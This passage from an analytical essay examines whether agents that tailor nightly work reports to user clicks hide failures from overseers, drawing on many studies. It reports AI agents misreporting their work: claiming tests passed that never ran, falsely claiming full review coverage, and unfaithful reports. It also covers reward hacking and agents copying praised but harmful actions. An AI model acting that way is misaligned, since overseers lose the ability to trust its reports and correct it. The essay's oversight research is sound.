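Liu, Zhang and Choi suggest that training on complaints may teach a model to guess what users want but haven't said, which helps with vague questions but interferes with following detailed instructions. They also found that requests whose answers drew praise were slightly more toxic than average. Users sometimes praised the chatbot for complying with a request it should have refused.

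### When learning on the job helps and when it decays

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) studied learning over much longer periods. Models with 0.6 or 1.7 billion parameters worked on 30 new tasks a day. Every night, software trained a small add-on to the model's weights on the attempts that a "judge" had accepted as successful. Kongsilp did 127 runs with different judges and settings, each lasting up to a year.

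One set of tasks involved buying products in a simulated online shop. When the model's work was judged by the true outcome, its score rose from 13 to about 62 out of 100 within a week and stayed there. When the model judged its own work, its score rose at first and then fell. In five year-long runs where it also received the user's reaction, its average score ended at 5.

Another approach used a separate model to read the users' reactions. The second version of this model counted polite goodbyes as approval. In one case the agent had bought nothing, and the user thanked it for trying and left. Three of five runs collapsed after training on one to three such conversations on the first night. A stricter version used only clear verdicts, and four of its five runs stayed close to the true-outcome runs for two weeks. But clear verdicts were scarce, and by day 60 those four runs had fallen to between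 9 and 22.

In the other set of tasks, the agent served simulated customers who could not see the database it was changing. The customers were sincerely satisfied, and the reading model correctly classified them as such. But in 80% of the conversations it accepted, the agent had failed at the task and the customer had thanked it. Over 30 days, the larger agent's success rate fell from 23% to 4%.

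Training on true outcomes did not prevent a decline here either. The larger agent fell from 23% to 13%, apparently because most of its lessons came from airline tasks and it got worse at the others. With only three runs per condition, the difference between 4% and 13% could be chance. The contrast is clearer on the airline tasks, where the agent ended at 35% when trained on true outcomes and 2% when trained on customers' reactions.

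Kongsilp concludes that learning from users worked only where the judge kept failures out of the lessons and the user could see the outcome. The models were small, the users were simulated, and in the shop the models mainly learned to complete a purchase. But the condition about visible outcomes does not depend on model size, because a reader who learns about the work only from the report cannot supply information the report leaves out.

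### What agents do with remembered reactions

An agent's memory can lead to similar shortcuts without any change to its weights. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) describes 40 test cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each case gave an agent a record of past actions, the feedback those actions had earned, and a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models of the time copied what had earned good feedback even though it harmed the user or the business. For example, a service agent might offer an unrequested refund because past refunds had pleased customers. The researchers designed the cases to tempt the agent, so the figure measures how susceptible the models were, not how often this happens in ordinary use.

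It is harder to get an agent to remember how a person likes to receive information. In *Why Bother Me Again?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) simulated four users over 99 sessions each. The users had 14 kinds of preference, such as how much detail they wanted, set separately for work and personal life. They never stated these preferences and only reacted to what the agent did.

Without memory, agents picked the right setting 49.6% of the time, compared with 45.2% for random choice. Three memory systems that searched past conversations did no better. A simpler system, which kept a running file of notes and gave the agent the whole file, reached 59.2%. But agents using it also tended to apply preferences to the wrong part of the user's life. For example, an agent might shorten a server report because the user had once complained about a long message on dinner plans.

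Even when told the right setting, the agents did not always follow it. They chose it almost every time, but five settings were hard to carry out, including "terse" and "hide", the setting for keeping the agent's reasoning out of view. Replies followed these five adequately in 60% of cases, compared with 95% for the other 25. One agent, for example, chose "hide" and then added a section with three reasons for its answer.

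These agents tended to report too much, whereas the argument about adaptive reporting predicts that they would report too little. An agent that learns only through memory may therefore narrow its reports slowly and unevenly. That offers little protection if the designer turns the learned preference into a rule, because software that lists only four headings will drop the others however much the model writes.

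## How an agent report differs from a feed

Premise 5 is that agent reports resemble feeds in the respects that matter. They are clearly alike in being personalized. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a paper on auditing AI agents, concludes from a case study that agents are closer to personalized social media than to search engines, because their behaviour changes measurably with the information they have about the user. Users often do not edit an agent's memory themselves, and many do not know how much information about them it contains.

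But a report also describes a particular piece of work and is written by the system that did it. It therefore differs from a feed in at least five ways, some of which strengthen the inference from feeds and some of which weaken it.

### Other sources of information

Voters can learn from other sources what their feed leaves out, which may explain the null results on political knowledge. An administrator who sleeps while an agent works has fewer chances to learn what its report leaves out. Yang, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* that developers rarely follow each action, so the report often becomes the main account of what happened.

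The administrator can also read the log, run the tests or question the agent, but people seem to use these sources sparingly. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). The developers rarely monitored action logs or the reasoning an agent writes out as it works, and mostly described reviewing finished output. They noticed trouble during a run from indirect signs, such as an unusually long running time. This may have been reasonable, because they mostly delegated small tasks that they could check at a glance. Similarly, *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites a study in which people using AI answer engines clicked few of the citations.

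This difference strengthens the inference from feeds for facts that reach the reader only through the report, because those null results offer little reassurance about such facts. A failed backup, for example, affects nobody until someone needs to restore a file. The inference is weaker for failures that people notice anyway, such as an outage of the company's website, which customers will call about.

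### An author that describes its own work

An agent, unlike a recommender, describes its own work, so an omission can hide the agent's mistake. The reader has no other account to compare with the report.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, measured how much of a coding agent's work appears in its final report, using 5,851 sessions in which developers worked with agents on real projects. A language model extracted the claims from each report, and the researchers matched them to actions in the log, such as reading a file or running a command. On average, the reports mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone recovered about a fifth of the log.

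The figure of one in eleven overstates the problem, because the method matched each claim to at most one action. A sentence about updating twelve settings files would count as mentioning one action. The median session had 59 actions and the median report had four claims, which could cover at most about 7% of those actions, however well the agent chose them. A report that mentioned every action would be as long as the log. Omission was not a sign of trouble either, since it was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

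The agents' choice of what to include is more worrying. About 32% of the claims announced an outcome, such as a fixed bug, while only 5.3% concerned something the agent had not done. The further an agent departed from its stated plan, the more its report tended to resemble the plan instead of the work it had done. In one session, the agent reported that all tests had passed, but the log showed that it had only searched the test files, not run them.

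*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested whether agents disclose gaps in their work. Twelve models from 2026 reviewed files in five tasks, such as deciding whether a payments service was ready for release. The files were short enough for every model to read in full, and the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as opening it.

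Agents admitted the gap in only 19.6% of these incomplete reviews. In 52.8% they falsely claimed to have covered everything, and in 27.5% they did not mention the gap. Agents that made the false claim missed 58% of the defects the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates do not describe ordinary use. Yang and colleagues came closer to ordinary use by sampling 435 reports from developers' sessions. They found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that was false or that the agent's records did not support.

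These studies show that an adaptive system would start from accounts that already leave out much of the bad news. They are not evidence that a feedback loop narrows reports, because none of them involved adaptive reporting. The loop could leave out more bad news by rewarding silence about mistakes, as it did with the simulated booking agent. It could also help, since an administrator who opened "Work not done" every morning would keep that heading in the report. Overall, the case for harm is stronger for agent reports than for feeds, because an agent can also lose information when it describes its own work.

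### Rare failures with high costs

Missing an item in a feed usually matters little, but most of the value of an agent's nightly reports on finished work may lie in a few lines from a few nights.

Suppose the maintenance agent's backup fails on 1 night in 200, and a failure that nobody notices costs the company $20,000 on average. If the backup line always lets the administrator avert the loss, it is worth:

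$20,000 × 1/200 = $100 a night

If the line takes five seconds to read and the administrator's time costs $72 an hour, reading it costs 10 cents, a thousandth of what the line is worth.

The click record is unlikely to reflect this. If failures are independent, the chance that 60 nights pass without one is 0.995⁶⁰, or about 74%, and in that case the clicks would contain no reaction to a failed backup. The agent would need 598 nights, or nearly 20 months, for a 95% chance of observing at least one failure.

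Even a failure during the trial would make little difference. Suppose the administrator opens the backup heading on 4 of 60 ordinary mornings, and a failure adds one more opening. The share rises from 0.067 to 0.083, still far below the 0.30 that earned fourth place in the report. Averaging over mornings counts the opening that saved $20,000 the same as one made out of curiosity.

The $100 also depends on what the administrator can see without a click. In the running example, the administrator opened the backup heading on 2 of 30 mornings. If the heading never shows the result and the administrator is no more likely to open it after a failure, listing the backup is worth only about $7 a night. Changing the heading to "Backup failed" whenever a backup fails would recover most of the rest of the $100.

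Uneven stakes strengthen the inference about harm. They also make clicks a worse guide to a report than to a feed.

### A few fixed parts and a single reader

The limit of four is a choice, because the nightly report has only eight parts and its designer could list all of them with a one-line result for each. Someone can also decide which of the eight must never disappear, which would be impossible for millions of videos. Narrowing is therefore easier to prevent in this kind of report than in a feed, so evidence from feeds applies less strongly to it.

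This advantage holds only when the work is routine. An agent that compares suppliers or repairs an unfamiliar program may make an assumption that doesn't fit under any heading chosen in advance. Its report could then contain nearly as wide a range of things as a feed.

The report has a single reader, so it collects less feedback than a feed. A feed that shows someone 100 posts a day collects 3,000 reactions in a month, and can add data from similar users. The nightly report collects 30 for each heading, so a holiday or a busy fortnight can change the ranking. The administrator also has no fellow readers who might mention what the report left out. But the designer can simply ask the administrator what they need to know. Homogenization could become a concern if a vendor trained a shared model on all its customers' reactions, but it isn't one for a single report.

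### Omissions that someone can check

Researchers can measure what an agent's report leaves out because the execution log records much of what the report should have included, whereas nobody has a list of everything a feed should have shown.

*What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines an agent's reports on 37 programming tasks. The agent investigated a problem, fixed it, ran tests and assessed the remaining risk, reporting at each stage. A language model turned facts from the agent's records into 4,799 questions, such as which test scripts the agent had created and what each one did. The researchers then had a model answer the questions from different material, and also asked the agent itself.

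| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The agent's reports | 52.0% |
| Everything visible in the terminal | 73.6% |
| The full record of the work | 92.7% |
| The agent itself, when asked | 93.6% |

Some of the missing facts mattered. The gap between the reports and the full record was 36 points even for facts that two models independently rated as useful to a supervisor. In one case, the agent found that a password change could cause a server error for someone who then visited the site from another device, but its progress reports did not convey this. The agent could answer almost any question about its work, but the user would have needed a reason to ask.

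Counting the topics a report mentions would also underestimate the problem. Two people examined a sample of the missing information. One estimated that 55% of it concerned facts the agent had mentioned without enough detail, and the other estimated 59%. An adaptive report could keep all eight headings and still omit much of what the administrator needs.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether restoring an omitted fact changes what the supervisor does next. The supervisor was a language model, not a real user. In each of 284 cases, it wrote its next instruction to the agent three times: from the reports alone, with an omitted fact restored, and with a fact it could already have known from the reports. Its instruction changed in 72% of cases with the omitted fact and 53% with the fact already available, a difference of 18.9 percentage points when averaged by task.

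The known facts are an important control because this supervisor evidently changed its instructions easily. The remaining difference is tentative evidence that some omissions affect decisions. A changed instruction is not necessarily better, and only one of the seven instructions the researchers inspected explicitly addressed the restored fact. A designer could run the same test with real users by restoring an omitted line on randomly chosen mornings and checking whether the administrator acts differently.

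Yang and colleagues built an automatic detector that also checks reports, by comparing their claims with the agent's earlier records. It found 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of its alarms were correct. But it checks only the claims a report makes, so a report that never mentioned backups would pass. A check for omissions has to start from the log and look for what the report left out.

People can check an agent's report. If they do, designers can discover and correct an omission before it causes harm, which weakens the inference from feeds to agents.

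### Could the agent judge importance without clicks?

Any current language model should rate a failed backup as more important than a routine update. An agent that relied on this rating would not need to count clicks, so the system in the backup example may seem unusually crude.

There is some evidence that instructions can set an agent's priorities. In *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026), capable models all ranked emergency patients well and consistently followed instructions about how to weigh different kinds of error. Without such instructions, their priorities varied from model to model, so the paper recommends stating the intended priorities in ordinary language. An administrator could do the same by telling the agent to report every failed backup.

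Models do less well when the importance of a fact is harder to see. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) gave models planning tasks with missing facts, which they could learn by asking a person. Some of these facts would change the plan, while others looked equally important but would not. The three models that regularly asked questions learned the facts that mattered only 5 to 12 percentage points more often than the facts that didn't. This difference disappeared on the largest tasks, where GPT-6.1 Sol asked an average of 11.2 questions per task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

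Models are also poor at predicting what will affect their own recommendations. *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber and colleagues, 2026) asked models to name in advance the questions that would determine a decision. Comparing many runs showed that the questions they named had little relation to the ones that mattered. *Behavioral Analysis of Information Salience in Large Language Models* (2025) asked 13 models for progressively shorter summaries and recorded which information they kept. Their choices were consistent but only weakly matched experts' ratings of importance.

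None of these studies tested nightly reports, and the models in the last one are now old. The studies suggest that an agent can be trusted to report obvious failures, especially under clear instructions, but may overlook an assumption that later proves decisive. In any case, the objection is a weak defence of adaptive reporting. A model with good judgement doesn't need click counts to decide what matters, and if clicks can override that judgement, the backup line can still disappear from the report.

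### The maker's interest in accuracy

A social network can profit from a feed that leaves its users misinformed. A company that sells a maintenance agent has more to lose from misleading reports, and good reason to prevent them, because its customers need the work to be right. Yang and colleagues found that after a developer challenged a false claim, handling it took an average of 4.3 more user turns. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in other sessions.

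This incentive works only if customers discover the problem. The administrator may not learn about a failed backup for months, and until then the maker's data show an administrator who finishes quickly each morning and doesn't complain. The omission can therefore score well on the maker's measurements, even though accuracy is in the maker's long-term interest.

Wanting accurate work is also not enough to produce it. Cursor wanted useful code and still had to correct two cases of reward hacking. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI traced false claims by its o3 model about its own actions to training that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained the model to admit failure on impossible tasks. OpenAI's later GPT-5.6 models were still misleading in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The incentive does weaken the comparison with commercial feeds, since the maker of a work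 tool should want to fix any omission it finds, but the maker still needs a way to find omissions.

### Long traces and short summaries

The best argument for leaving things out is that people do not read long reports carefully. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of this, each with 12 people. The studies used a web-browsing agent that displays a trace, a step-by-step account of its work with explanations and screenshots.

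In the first study, participants used the agent for tasks such as comparing the cost of annual passes and daily tickets for an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts at this task were wrong. In six, the agent had guessed the child's ticket price because it could not find it, and only three participants noticed. Many participants found the agent's trace long and repetitive.

The second study gave participants summaries of the trace, though the full trace remained available. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants recognized this 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a cited explanation and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. Each format was used for different tasks, so the ranking is uncertain. Participants often accepted a wrong answer because the agent's overall process seemed reasonable. A summary can make a process look reasonable by leaving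 out the step that went wrong.

The third study compared the ordinary trace with one linked to a checklist. Participants who correctly spotted an error took 230 seconds on average with the checklist and 271 without it. Overall accuracy was 77% with the checklist and 73% without it, a difference too small to mean much with 12 people. But when participants wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the checklist and 3.6 without it.

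Better presentation can help more than this. Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *From Watching to Steering*, had 20 people answer questions about excerpts from coding sessions. They answered 95% correctly in an average of 44 seconds with a structured display of the agent's actions, compared with 76% in 100 seconds with the ordinary log. The benefit may have been so much larger because the questions told participants what to look for, whereas readers of a report must first notice that something is wrong. In separate interviews, experienced users doubted summaries that agents wrote about themselves and preferred displays based on recorded actions.

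The objection is right that sending the administrator the whole log would not solve the problem, but that does not mean clicks should decide what to cut. Xu and colleagues had a model use the full record of the work to rewrite reports at roughly the same length. The share of questions that a reader could answer rose from 67% to 75%. The agent might not write such a report by itself, but the result shows that a report can be more informative without being longer.

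### An expert who skips the tests and a reader who stops reading

Some readers have good reasons for ignoring part of a report. For example, an expert may never open the results of passing tests because the number in the heading is enough. An agent that learned to leave out those details would save the expert time without omitting anything the expert needs. But if the agent instead learned that the expert does not care about tests, it might also leave out failures, or the fact that the tests never ran.

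The agent would need to learn separately about passing, failing and missing tests. It has plenty of evidence about passing tests and perhaps none about the other two. If it also removes the line about tests completely, the expert can no longer tell a successful run from no run at all. A short "412 passed" avoids this without making the expert read the details.

Now suppose that after the first thirty mornings the administrator trusts the agent enough to stop opening anything. Suppose also that the agent lists every part with a share of at least 0.25, a threshold like the one in Cursor's simplified reward, and keeps updating the shares of the parts it lists.

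| Part of the report | Openings in first 30 mornings | Disappears after |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | 9 | 7 unread mornings |
| Tests | 18 | 43 unread mornings |
| Changes made | 22 | 59 unread mornings |
| Summary | 29 | 87 unread mornings |

In less than three months, the report is empty. The agent earned the administrator's trust by working well, but the rule counts that trust as a loss of interest.

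Under the four-highest rule, the share for "Cost" would keep falling until, after 38 unread mornings, it was just below the 0.13 recorded for "Work not done", which would take its place. The same run of unread mornings can therefore empty the report under one rule and bring back a useful heading under another, and neither change reflects what the administrator needs.

A better system would treat a long run of unopened reports as missing data. It might also stop sending routine reports and contact the administrator only when something goes wrong. The administrator would then need a separate sign that the agent is still running, since a broken agent would also send no warnings.

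### What the corrections would require

**Exploration** would require a fifth slot in the report, as before. If that slot now rotates through the four missing headings in a fixed order, the backup status appears every fourth morning, and the administrator would learn about a single night's failure the next day only a quarter of the time. If the administrator must learn of it that morning to avert the $100 loss, the slot would prevent an average of only $25 of it. If the problem continues until someone fixes it, a fixed rotation will reveal it within four mornings, whereas choosing a heading at random each morning has about a 6% chance of omitting the backup status for ten mornings in a row.

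Exploration is a reasonable spot check, but a slow way to learn about rare events. The backup heading would appear on the morning after a failure only about once every 800 nights, or a little over two years. The agent would then have seen the administrator react only once.

Reweighting would require exploration and a record of each heading's chance of appearing. Suppose the backup heading has a one in four chance of appearing each morning, appears on 10 of 40 mornings and is opened once. The corrected rate is 0.10. This is a fair estimate of how often the administrator would open the heading if it always appeared, but it is still too low for the heading to be included in the report.

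The record of clicks still contains no information about the $20,000. A designer could multiply the chance of each event by its cost, but someone would have to estimate both numbers. Those estimates would then determine whether the line appears, with very little contribution from the clicks.

To exempt consequential lines from learning, someone would have to decide in advance what the administrator must always see. For the nightly report, the list might include failed backups, unfinished work and any use of new permissions. Exempting only the failure makes more sense than exempting the whole heading it appears under. With one failure in 200 nights, the line would appear about twice a year and take up almost no attention.

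The software around the agent should use the log to trigger these lines where it can, because agents often give incomplete accounts of their own work. It also needs to detect when an expected event did not happen. For example, it could add a warning if the log shows no completed backup by four in the morning. The warning should state the problem plainly, since some participants in the study by Dissanayake and colleagues produced evidence of a defect without recognizing it.

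Giving the administrator something to check also helps. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) proposes that agents supply verification material suited to the task and the user, such as a short explanation of how a data-processing program handled missing values. For backups, this might be the number of files saved and the date of the last successful restore.

Exempt lines have drawbacks too. If the backup check raises a false alarm on 1 night in 20, the administrator will see about 18 false alarms a year and only two real ones. The administrator may then start ignoring the alarms, like clinicians who override most of their alerts. To prevent this, someone would have to keep the list short, track the false alarms and update the checks when the work changes.

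A list can't include failures that nobody foresaw. Exploration and regular comparisons between the log and the report could catch some of them, but neither would be reliable. The agent could still learn from clicks how to order routine results and how much detail to give, where a mistake would usually waste only a few seconds of the administrator's time.
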